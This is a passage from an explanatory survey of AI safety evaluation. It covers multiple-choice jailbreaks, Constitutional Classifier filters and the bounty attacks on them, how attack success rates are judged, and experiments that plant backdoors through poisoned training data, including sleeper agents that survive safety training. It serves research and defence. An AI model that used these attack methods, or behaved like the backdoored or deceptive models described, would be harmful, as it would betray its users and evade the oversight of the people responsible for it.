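Model-written prompts can also expose a weakness that instruction tuning left behind, without a long conversation or an elaborate attack. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions. The model has learned both to refuse harmful requests and to pick an answer from a list when asked. If every option is harmful and none allows it to decline, the two behaviors conflict.

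A customer of the appliance company could produce a harmless version of this conflict. The chatbot might correctly refuse to write in German, but if the customer gave it four German sentences and asked which was the best reply, it might choose one and explain its choice in German. The rule still applies, but the company's training examples may never have included a request to choose from a list.

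Chen and colleagues wrote 300 such questions, each in Chinese and English, and tested 14 models in seven formats, from an open question to increasingly demanding tasks. On the Chinese questions, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 1.0 per cent for open questions to 31.0 per cent for one of the multiple-choice formats, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 0.0 to 72.3 per cent. The models were doing more than naming an option, since the average rate across models also rose under a stricter measure that counted only replies with concrete harmful content, from 4.7 to 53.4 per cent in Chinese and from 5.0 to 51.7 per cent in English. For many models the rate fell again when the question required still more detail, perhaps because the harm became easier to recognise.

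Three language models then each wrote 300 more questions, all in Chinese, which were much more effective than the human-written ones. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on at most 5.7 per cent of the human-written Chinese questions in any format, but on 57.0 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.7 per cent of those by Qwen3-Max and 99.7 per cent of those by GPT-5. GPT-5 failed on at most 1.7 per cent of the human-written questions, but on 82.7 per cent of its own.

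This could mean that stronger models write better test questions, or that they write milder ones. Chen and colleagues say that the generated questions may differ in wording, directness and closeness to the boundary between harmful and harmless. If some are borderline, answering them is a less serious failure than answering the human-written questions. The researchers also used only the looser measure of failure on the generated sets, so a failure rate near 100 per cent there does not mean that nearly every reply contained dangerous detail.

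The control experiments strengthen the evidence for the basic weakness. Keeping the harmful questions but replacing the options with harmless ones cut the strict failure rate for four models from between 26.7 and 71.0 per cent to at most 2.0 per cent. The models still chose options, so the multiple-choice format alone did not cause the harm. In a separate test with GPT-4o, removing the options cut the failure rate from 31.0 to 8.7 per cent, while removing the request for an explanation hardly changed it.

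Adding an option to refuse reduced the failure rate on the English questions from 34.3 to 1.3 per cent for GPT-4o and from 96.7 to 6.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, but only from 70.0 to 64.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rarely chose the new option. In most applications, the company that designs the form or menu can add such an option, but it cannot when a user writes the whole question.

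Further training worked better for the Llama model. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned it only on harmful questions paired with refusals, and it began to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions as well. They then fine-tuned on 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions with normal answers. On 60 new harmful questions, the failure rate dropped from 65.0 per cent to zero, and the model still answered all 60 harmless test questions, with slightly better accuracy than before. The pilot covered only one small model and one format, but the result is what one would expect if the original fault was a gap in generalisation, since training on examples of the missing case fixed it.

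### Generated attacks as training data

Perez and colleagues suggested several uses for the failures they found, including removing bad examples from training data and training a model not to repeat its harmful replies. Anthropic later used model-written attacks to train filters outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one filter for what users send and another for what the model replies.

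The system starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and the researchers translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary them. They also give the model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it to write new attacks. They add many harmless requests so that the filters learn what to let through. If the rules change, they can generate new training examples without waiting for real attacks.

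The output filter checks a reply while the model is still writing it. After k tokens, it estimates p(y = 1 | t_1, …, t_k), the probability that the complete reply will be harmful given the tokens so far. It stops the reply when this estimate passes a threshold. During training, the loss includes the filter's error at every k, which trains the filter to detect harmful replies early.

Anthropic tested a prototype with human attackers before it had a practical version. It invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for ten forbidden questions, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype resisted the attacks partly by being so strict that it also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

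An improved version of the filters was much more usable. Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test on Claude with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, in which the filters reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent.

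Sharma and colleagues measured the starting rate of 86 per cent after removing prompts that failed even against a model without safety training, so it does not estimate how often attacks succeeded in ordinary use. On a sample of the prompts that people had written against the prototype, the attack success rate was about 14 per cent with safety training alone, 2 per cent with an input filter and 0.5 per cent with both filters. The questions and scoring rules also differed between the two tests. The filters helped greatly in both, but the size of the improvement depends on which attacks are included.

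Another concern is that the same team generated both the training and test attacks. Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this with 5,681 test prompts that used techniques absent from the training variations, including some entirely new attacks. A public demonstration in February 2025 provided a more independent test. According to Anthropic, the 339 participants who got past at least one of its eight questions spent roughly 3,700 hours on the attempt. No one got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, including one who had found a universal jailbreak.

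The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants could see from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged when people began to succeed. But it showed that a system that blocked 95 per cent of generated attacks could fail completely against one inventive person. A high block rate is still useful because it makes successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out.

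### The second generation of filters

Further testing showed that the older filters were vulnerable because they judged the request and the reply separately, and either could look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a filter that reads both together. This improved protection but required 50 per cent more computation than the earlier pair of filters.

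The researchers offset the extra computation by using two stages. The first is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates harm from the model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. Suspicious exchanges, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, go to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language model. Their errors are more independent than those of two separate language models, so each can catch some attacks that the other misses.

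Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions by having people search for attacks on them. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older filters (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
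|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100.0 | 0.01871 | 0.073 |
| Single filter for whole exchanges | 150.0 | 0.00885 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036 |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050 |

The saving in computation is large and fairly easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds only about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 per cent for the original. It also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, measured against the figure published in 2025. The drop is only about a third when measured against the older filters as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt them, and the two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final one. All of these rates are very low.

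The improvement in security is less certain because people found so few vulnerabilities. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older filters and one in 198,000 against the final system. The lower rate is encouraging, but it could partly be luck. If the final system had been no better than the older filters, the expected number would have been about 3.7, with roughly a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and the attackers equally skilled.

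Even when an attack gets past the filters, disguising the request can make the model less capable, which gives some protection. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 and 49.0 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of testing. The bounty programme for the two-stage version without a probe had also turned up none, but experts outside the programme later found several, with considerable effort and automated tools.

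## How a successful attack is judged and counted

To calculate an attack success rate, researchers have to decide which replies count as successes and what total to divide by. Either decision can greatly change the result.

The easiest way to judge a reply is refusal matching. A program searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and records a successful attack if it finds none. This method wrongly counts replies as successes when they refuse in unusual wording, or when they agree to help but offer nothing usable. It also misses replies that apologise and then comply.

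These empty replies inflated many early results, as Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Five people rated 1,361 replies to harmful requests, and the researchers took the median for each reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal matching scored replies an average of 0.48 higher than people did. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so methods that people found more effective tended to rank lower.

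StrongREJECT uses a judge model to rate whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. The score is (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2, where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two values run from 0 to 1. A reply that agrees to help but has no content scores close to zero. On average, these scores were only 0.012 higher than human scores.

Souly and colleagues also found a reason for the empty replies. They applied 37 jailbreak methods to a model without safety training, so that any change in its scores reflected ability rather than willingness. The methods that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to make this model's answers worse. There were exceptions, and the most effective methods in their tests used one language model to attack another.

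### Classifiers, scales and human reviewers

A judge model can be a classifier trained for this task or a general chat model that follows written grading instructions. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared both kinds with human labels on 596 replies. The classifier found 97.4 per cent of the harmful replies (its recall), and 83.5 per cent of the replies it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three small chat models had similar or better precision, at 81 to 94 per cent, but their recall ranged from 6 to 65 per cent. The same replies could therefore produce very different success rates depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the grading instructions, and larger chat models may do much better. Harmless additions to a reply changed many of the chat models' verdicts.

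Chat models often grade responses on a scale, which records partial compliance but requires a cut-off for success. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 and counts any score of at least 3, whereas Hagendorff and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 and counted only a 5. A half-useful answer could therefore count as a success under the first cut-off but not the second.

Human review is the usual standard for checking judge models, but people also struggle with partial compliance. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies and settled their disagreements, but they classed only 132 as clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of those. The sample included many hard cases by design, so this isn't an estimate of GPT-4o's usual accuracy. The appliance company would have the same difficulty with a reply that opens with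 a German greeting and continues in English, so its reviewers need a rule for such cases before they start.

Judge models seem to be least accurate on replies that already look suspicious. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit with 6,642 human labels, in which four judge models performed close to chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies. However, another judge had already flagged every reply in the audit, so the obvious refusals were missing. The labellers also rated willingness to comply, even when the content was wrong, while StrongREJECT is meant to measure usefulness, so some of the apparent errors may come from differing definitions of harm.

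### Answers that would not work

An answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method called SEAV that checks for this. It splits a reply into steps, and a language model compares each step with web search results. The model then identifies which steps depend on others and checks whether they are in a workable order. Instructions for descaling a kettle would fail this check if rinsing out the descaler came before adding it. Finally, SEAV scores the reply from 0 to 1 for how far someone could get by following it, and counts any score above 0.25 as a success.

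The researchers applied SEAV to multi-step replies that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Original successes | Successes under SEAV | Reclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0 |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7 |

SEAV rejected 58 of the 245 replies that the benchmarks had labelled as successes, or about 24 per cent. The two methods disagreed on these replies, and nobody independently checked which was right. The researchers did not re-examine replies labelled as failures, so the count of successes could not rise.

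The evidence that SEAV is more accurate is mixed. One test used 154 replies in which models deliberately misled the user instead of refusing. SEAV still counted 42.2 per cent of them as successful attacks, compared with 57.8 per cent for a plain judge model and 95.5 per cent for StrongREJECT. On 262 replies with human labels, SEAV and StrongREJECT were about equally accurate, at 91.6 and 92.0 per cent. SEAV costs about $200 per thousand replies, and vague instructions can pass its checks.

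Whether a wrong answer should count as a successful attack depends on the purpose of the test. An estimate of how much a model could help a criminal should leave out instructions that don't work. A guardrail test should usually include them, because the model ought to have refused, and Wu and colleagues accept this for requests that a model should never answer. Accuracy hardly matters in a test for a backdoor. If the appliance chatbot replies in German after the trigger, the backdoor works even if the advice about the kettle is wrong.

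### Judging what an agent does

Software agents can cause harm without writing anything harmful, because they also make tool calls, which are commands that send an email, change a file or make a payment. If the appliance chatbot could issue refunds, it might refuse an improper request in the chat and pay the customer anyway. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents cases in which models refuse in words but make a forbidden tool call. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), five models made unsafe tool calls for 10 to 52 per cent of the harmful requests they had refused in chat.

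Judges trained on text are poorly prepared for cases such as data theft and malware. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, note that most content safety datasets contain few or no examples of them. For some of these behaviours they used programmed detectors, which may miss harm that takes an unexpected form or mistake an unfamiliar refusal for a successful attack. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) calls such programs "precise but brittle". It judges an agent unsafe only if a concrete harmful outcome occurs, so an agent that opens a fraudulent website but enters no personal data counts as safe.

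*BraveGuard* (2026) found that existing safety classifiers caught about 20 to 29 per cent of unsafe agent runs, while classifiers trained on agents' actions in such runs caught about 82 to 92 per cent. The main test runs came from the same agent software as the training runs, which probably favoured the trained classifiers.

Even a complete record of an agent's actions may not reveal the harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a file to a group, as requested, when the group includes an outsider. The paper compares a judge that read the record with one that inspected the files and websites the agent left behind. In two test environments, the judge that read the record found 35 of 66 confirmed harms, the one that inspected files and websites found 60, and together they found 62. In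 a third environment, the inspecting judge raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless runs, compared with six for the judge that read the record.

### Attempts, items and best results

Suppose every verdict is correct. The appliance company tests two chatbots with the same ten requests for a German reply, sending each request to each chatbot ten times. With chatbot A, one request succeeds nine times, six succeed once each and three never succeed. With chatbot B, two requests succeed six times each, one succeeds three times and seven never succeed.

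| What the company counts | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 15 of 100 (15%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Items on which most attempts succeed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Items on which the best of ten attempts succeeds | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

The chatbots are equally safe per attempt. With a single attempt per item, each would fail on 15 per cent of the items on average, although chatbot A could by chance fail on anything from none to seven. More requests usually work on chatbot B, but chatbot A is much more vulnerable to someone who keeps trying.

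Published comparisons sometimes count successes differently for each method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper that reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for a rival. The 89 per cent came from selecting the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the rival method got one reply per request.

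Repeating a request without altering it can greatly raise the measured success rate. Another study had reported a success rate of 31 per cent for unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, with one reply to each. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 highly varied replies to each of that study's 160 requests, and for 83 per cent of the requests at least one reply counted as a success. They used a different judge, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. Some of the requests were also not harmful. Of ten about political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

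### When most flags are wrong

Judge errors matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 replies, or 2 per cent, are harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 180 harmful replies and 490 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 6.7 per cent. Only about 27 per cent of its flags are right, even though it classifies almost 95 per cent of all replies correctly.

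If the judge's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the reported rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives it as θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), where p is the reported rate, q₁ is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and q₀ is the share of harmless replies that it clears (its specificity). In this example, the formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02, the true rate. With this judge, reported rates are too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

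The correction depends heavily on knowing the judge's specificity accurately. If the judge flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless replies instead of 5 per cent, the same reported rate would be consistent with no harmful replies. In one example from Lee and colleagues with a reported rate of 30 per cent, it takes about 200 human-labelled replies to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of that size would be far too wide for measuring a rate of 2 per cent.

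Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false flags but doesn't add the harmful replies that the judge missed. The precision must also come from a test set with about the same share of harmful replies as the set being scored. On a test set where half the replies were harmful, the judge in the example would have a precision of about 95 per cent, and the correction would barely change the 6.7 per cent.

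A judge's false positives matter more when an attack is scored on the best of many attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent, ten harmless replies to one request will produce at least one false success about 40 per cent of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one comparison in which the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful). The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

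### Agreement between judges

Researchers often support a judge's verdicts by showing that other judges agree. In the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, the three judges had a mean intraclass correlation of 0.883, which is good, but a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.516, which is only moderate. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between replies rather than between judges. It drops only slightly if one judge gives a reply 4 and another gives it 5.

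Kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of identical verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. In its ordinary form, it counts scores of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 0 and 5. The judges therefore probably agreed on roughly how harmful a reply was, but less often on its exact score. Only a 5 counted as a success, so the lower figure better indicates how reliable the success rate is.

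Kappa can also be low because failures are rare. If two judges each flag five of 100 replies and only two of those replies are the same, they agree on 94 replies but have a kappa of only 0.37. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports a higher kappa, 0.738, with only 86 per cent agreement between its judge and a human.

Agreement among judges doesn't prove that they are right. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous but contradicted the human labels. Judges from different companies, like the five in the red-team study of Fable 5, may share fewer mistakes, but checking this requires human labels.

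### What makes two rates comparable

Attack success rates for two systems may not be comparable even when the judge and the counting method are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two systems each produce harmful replies half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each. The judge flags 76 per cent of harmful and 16 per cent of harmless replies from the first system, but 90 and 30 per cent from the second, so the reported success rates are 46 and 60 per cent. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a successful attack, but rarely made this error with other models.

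In tests for poisoning, a clean control model reduces this problem if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. The false flags then largely cancel out when the tester subtracts the control's measured success rate from the poisoned model's. With the judge from the base-rate example, the measured difference would be 85 per cent of the true one.

Two rates are comparable only if both reports state what counts as a failure, where the test items came from and whether answering them would really break the rule. The reports must also give the number of attempts per item and say whether the rate counts attempts, items or best results. They must name the judge and its cut-off, and give its sensitivity and specificity on human-labelled replies, separately for each target model and attack method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reports should say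 whether they corrected the rate, how many labelled replies they used and which sources of random variation the confidence interval covers. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can reverse their ranking.

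## Experiments that poison training data on purpose

Researchers who poison a model know what they planted and can train a clean control, so their attack success rates are easier to interpret than those of most jailbreak tests. They usually check whether poisoning made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

### Small amounts of bad data in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning was an obvious early target because its datasets are small and often include contributions from strangers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples from ten classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable or a comment is toxic. The poisoned examples were meant to make the models treat any text mentioning a chosen name as positive. With 100 of them, a 3-billion-parameter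 model misclassified 92.8 per cent of negative texts containing the name. These texts came from 13 tasks that were not in the training data, so the model had learned something about the name itself. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

Checking labels would not necessarily catch such an attack. Even when every poisoned example was correctly labelled, 100 of them produced a misclassification rate of 55.6 per cent, and 400 produced 77.6 per cent.

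Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment, but not in a second one, which aimed to ruin the model's answers on any task whose text mentioned the name. In the second experiment, scores fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 points for the largest.

Wan and colleagues also tried two defences. Models learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the ordinary ones, so stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the misclassification rate from 92.8 to 21.4 per cent, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 per cent. The second defence was to remove the 6.3 per cent of examples with the highest loss. This removed half the poison, and a retrained model misclassified 35.2 per cent of the texts. A developer who doesn't know whether the data contains poison would have to accept lower accuracy or discard training examples without knowing whether doing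 so helped.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1 to 10 per cent of a set of 52,000 training examples. One version made models mention a brand in answers to unrelated questions, and another made them refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse. Both behaviours carried over to new questions, and the answers remained about as fluent as before. Routine tests could find the behaviour because it appears in ordinary use, but only if testers counted brand mentions.

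In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared many more models and versions of an attack. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks plus ten poisoned examples from another task. The poisoned task was writing a poem from a title, writing a story from a few facts, or expanding a summary into a story. The planted behaviour was to mention a particular thing, or a kind of thing such as a year or a place. The task itself acts as the trigger, so the attacker needs no special phrase.

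On average, the attacks succeeded in 38.8 per cent of replies on the poem task and in 22.0 and 12.3 per cent on the two story tasks. Sun and colleagues also report that the success rate exceeded 70 per cent for 11 of the 12 models, counting only the most successful of 16 versions of the attack on each model. That figure is useful for judging how much damage a well-chosen attack could do, but it greatly overstates how often a typical one succeeds.

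Some successes may also be coincidences. A reply counted as a success if it contained the planted word or, in some versions, any word from a list, and an unpoisoned model may well mention a common animal in a poem. The original models never mentioned the planted words on unrelated tasks, but this is weak evidence of how often they would do so in poems.

The poisoning was hard to notice from the models' behaviour. The planted words appeared in only 0.47 per cent of replies on unrelated tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average. Searching the training data for suspicious words would also have missed some of the words the models produced. In one version, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models learned the general rule of mentioning a year and produced 39 different years on average.

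Model size made no significant difference, but the training method did. Many developers save computing power with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The average success rate was 43.1 per cent with LoRA and 4.7 per cent when training updated all the weights. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, which could explain part of the gap because each training step changed the weights more.

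### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Pretraining data is the easiest for an outsider to poison, but the poison is mixed with billions of tokens of other text. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents could still have an effect. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, generally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. These documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger.

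Gibberish is easy to measure with perplexity, exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})), where T is the number of tokens. Perplexity is low for text that a language model can predict well and high for nonsense. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the text had noticeably broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of all four sizes finished training with a rise of more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

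An attacker would gain far more from controlling what a software agent does than from making a model output gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes an attempt to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program on the user's computer. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean data for instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. One version of the backdoor responded to a rare string, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other responded to a kind of ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request.

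The paper reports a success rate of about 92 per cent for the largest model. The researchers sampled 32 of the agent's responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the command. The table gives this rate beside the share of individual samples that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Prompts with a success in 32 samples (%) | Individual samples that succeeded (%) |
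|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 | 1.8 |

The researchers justify the first measure by arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for estimating the eventual danger. For a single request containing the trigger, the relevant figure is 50.9 per cent, which is still alarming.

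The rare string's successes must also have clustered on a few prompts. If each sample had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of success, about 44 per cent of prompts would have produced at least one success in 32 samples, but only 10.5 per cent did. Results varied widely between training runs too. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate over 32 samples for the model with 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent.

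These rates are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. The other kind reached only 3.2 per cent on the largest model with the ordinary trigger, even when one success in 32 samples was enough. An experiment that tried only the weaker kind would have made the danger look small.

The poison almost certainly caused the behaviour. Models trained without it never produced the command, and when the trigger was absent, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. The test checked the agent's output for the command without running it, but a judge model rated 98.5 per cent of the commands that followed the ordinary trigger as ones that would have worked. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for the clean control, so the benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning.

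### A number of documents or a share of the data

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data it required, and the choice of measure greatly affects how practical an attack looks. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1 per cent of them would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment, whereas one person could plausibly produce 250 documents, if that number is enough. Souly and colleagues argue that growth in training data helps the attacker, since it creates more places to plant documents without raising the number required.

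Their fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Varying the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted the formula A = (2/n)^(0.9^b), where A is the attack success rate, n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. For a fixed success rate, b grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. If n increases from 1,000 to 100,000, b has to rise by only about 17 per cent to keep the success rate at 80 per cent. The formula summarises this experiment and is not a general law, since other formulas might fit the same results.

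The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant only while everything else stays the same. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90. Repetition also matters. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the model saw each of the 100 poisoned examples ten times, and the attack was much weaker after only two passes.

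The behaviour the attacker wants probably matters most. In the agent experiment, 0.1 per cent of the data amounted to roughly 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the number that sufficed for gibberish. The researchers also tried smaller amounts with the rare string and the largest model. In a single training run for each amount, the success rate over 32 samples was 20.0 per cent with the full amount, 0.8 per cent with a tenth of it and 1.4 per cent with 2,500 documents. The backdoor still worked occasionally with 2,500 documents, but not reliably. The paper did not test smaller amounts with the ordinary trigger, which might have worked better with fewer documents.

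That experiment can't show whether the count or the share of poisoned data matters, because every model saw the same number of tokens, so the two always changed together. It does suggest that larger models learn more from the same poison. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, larger models also saw more clean text, which could have diluted the poison and cancelled out this effect. But when the researchers trained their two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, they got similar results, so the clean text seems to have diluted the poison very little.

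Other kinds of poisoning seem to depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of preference data in which poisoning less than about 5 per cent failed to create a backdoor that worked for all requests. In another study it cites, replacing a quarter of the poisoned data with clean data almost eliminated the effect. The number of poisoned examples is the better guide for simple behaviours planted in pretraining, where Souly and colleagues have shown convincingly that a tiny poisoned share does not mean a model is safe. For other behaviours and stages, neither the number nor the share means much without the size of the dataset, the number of passes and the learning rate.

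### What later training removes

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training removes what a model learned from poisoned data. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and code with exploitable flaws when it stated the next, then put the models through standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training among the methods that such backdoors survived. According to *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process.

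Adversarial training could even make things worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Suppose the appliance company's testers find several messages that get German replies and train the chatbot to answer them in English. If these messages merely resemble the trigger, the chatbot may learn to reply in German only to the exact phrase. This would fix the known failures but also remove the near misses that might have led a later search to the trigger.

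The researchers fully controlled the training that planted these backdoors, so the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but not that an outsider could establish one as firmly with a few web pages. Souly and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the removal methods tested in *Sleeper Agents*, especially on smaller models.

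Their own attempt at removal was much more successful. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. After 100 of these examples, the attack success rate was below 30 per cent. In a poisoned Pythia model, similar training brought it close to zero. None of the examples needed to contain the trigger phrase, so the appliance company could try the same repair without finding it.

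But the company can do this only because it has seen a German reply. The clean post-training in the agent experiment contained nothing aimed at the attacker's command, and it did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the success rate over 32 samples was 30.2 per cent after pretraining, 92.0 per cent after instruction tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. The first figure is probably low because the model had not yet learned the chat format. A tester who examined the model before instruction tuning would have seriously underestimated the backdoor.

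An earlier pretraining study, which Souly and colleagues discuss, fits the same pattern. Backdoors that produced gibberish survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while most of those that made the model comply with harmful requests did not. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, but there is no particular reason for it to cover gibberish. It seems to weaken backdoors mainly when its examples address the planted behaviour, although *Sleeper Agents* shows that even such examples are not always enough.

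It is uncertain how well these results carry over to commercial models. The agent experiment used only about 140,000 examples for instruction tuning and had no mid-training stage, so more extensive training might weaken the backdoor further. But the attack's success rose with model size in every version of the experiment, and commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters.

Persistence matters especially to developers who build agents from other people's materials. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes three ways an agent could acquire a backdoor: from its training data, from a base model that already contains one, or from the environment where developers record an agent's actions to use as training examples. In the last case, the attacker doesn't need access to the training pipeline, because the developer unknowingly collects the poisoned examples.

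### When clean data makes the poison stronger

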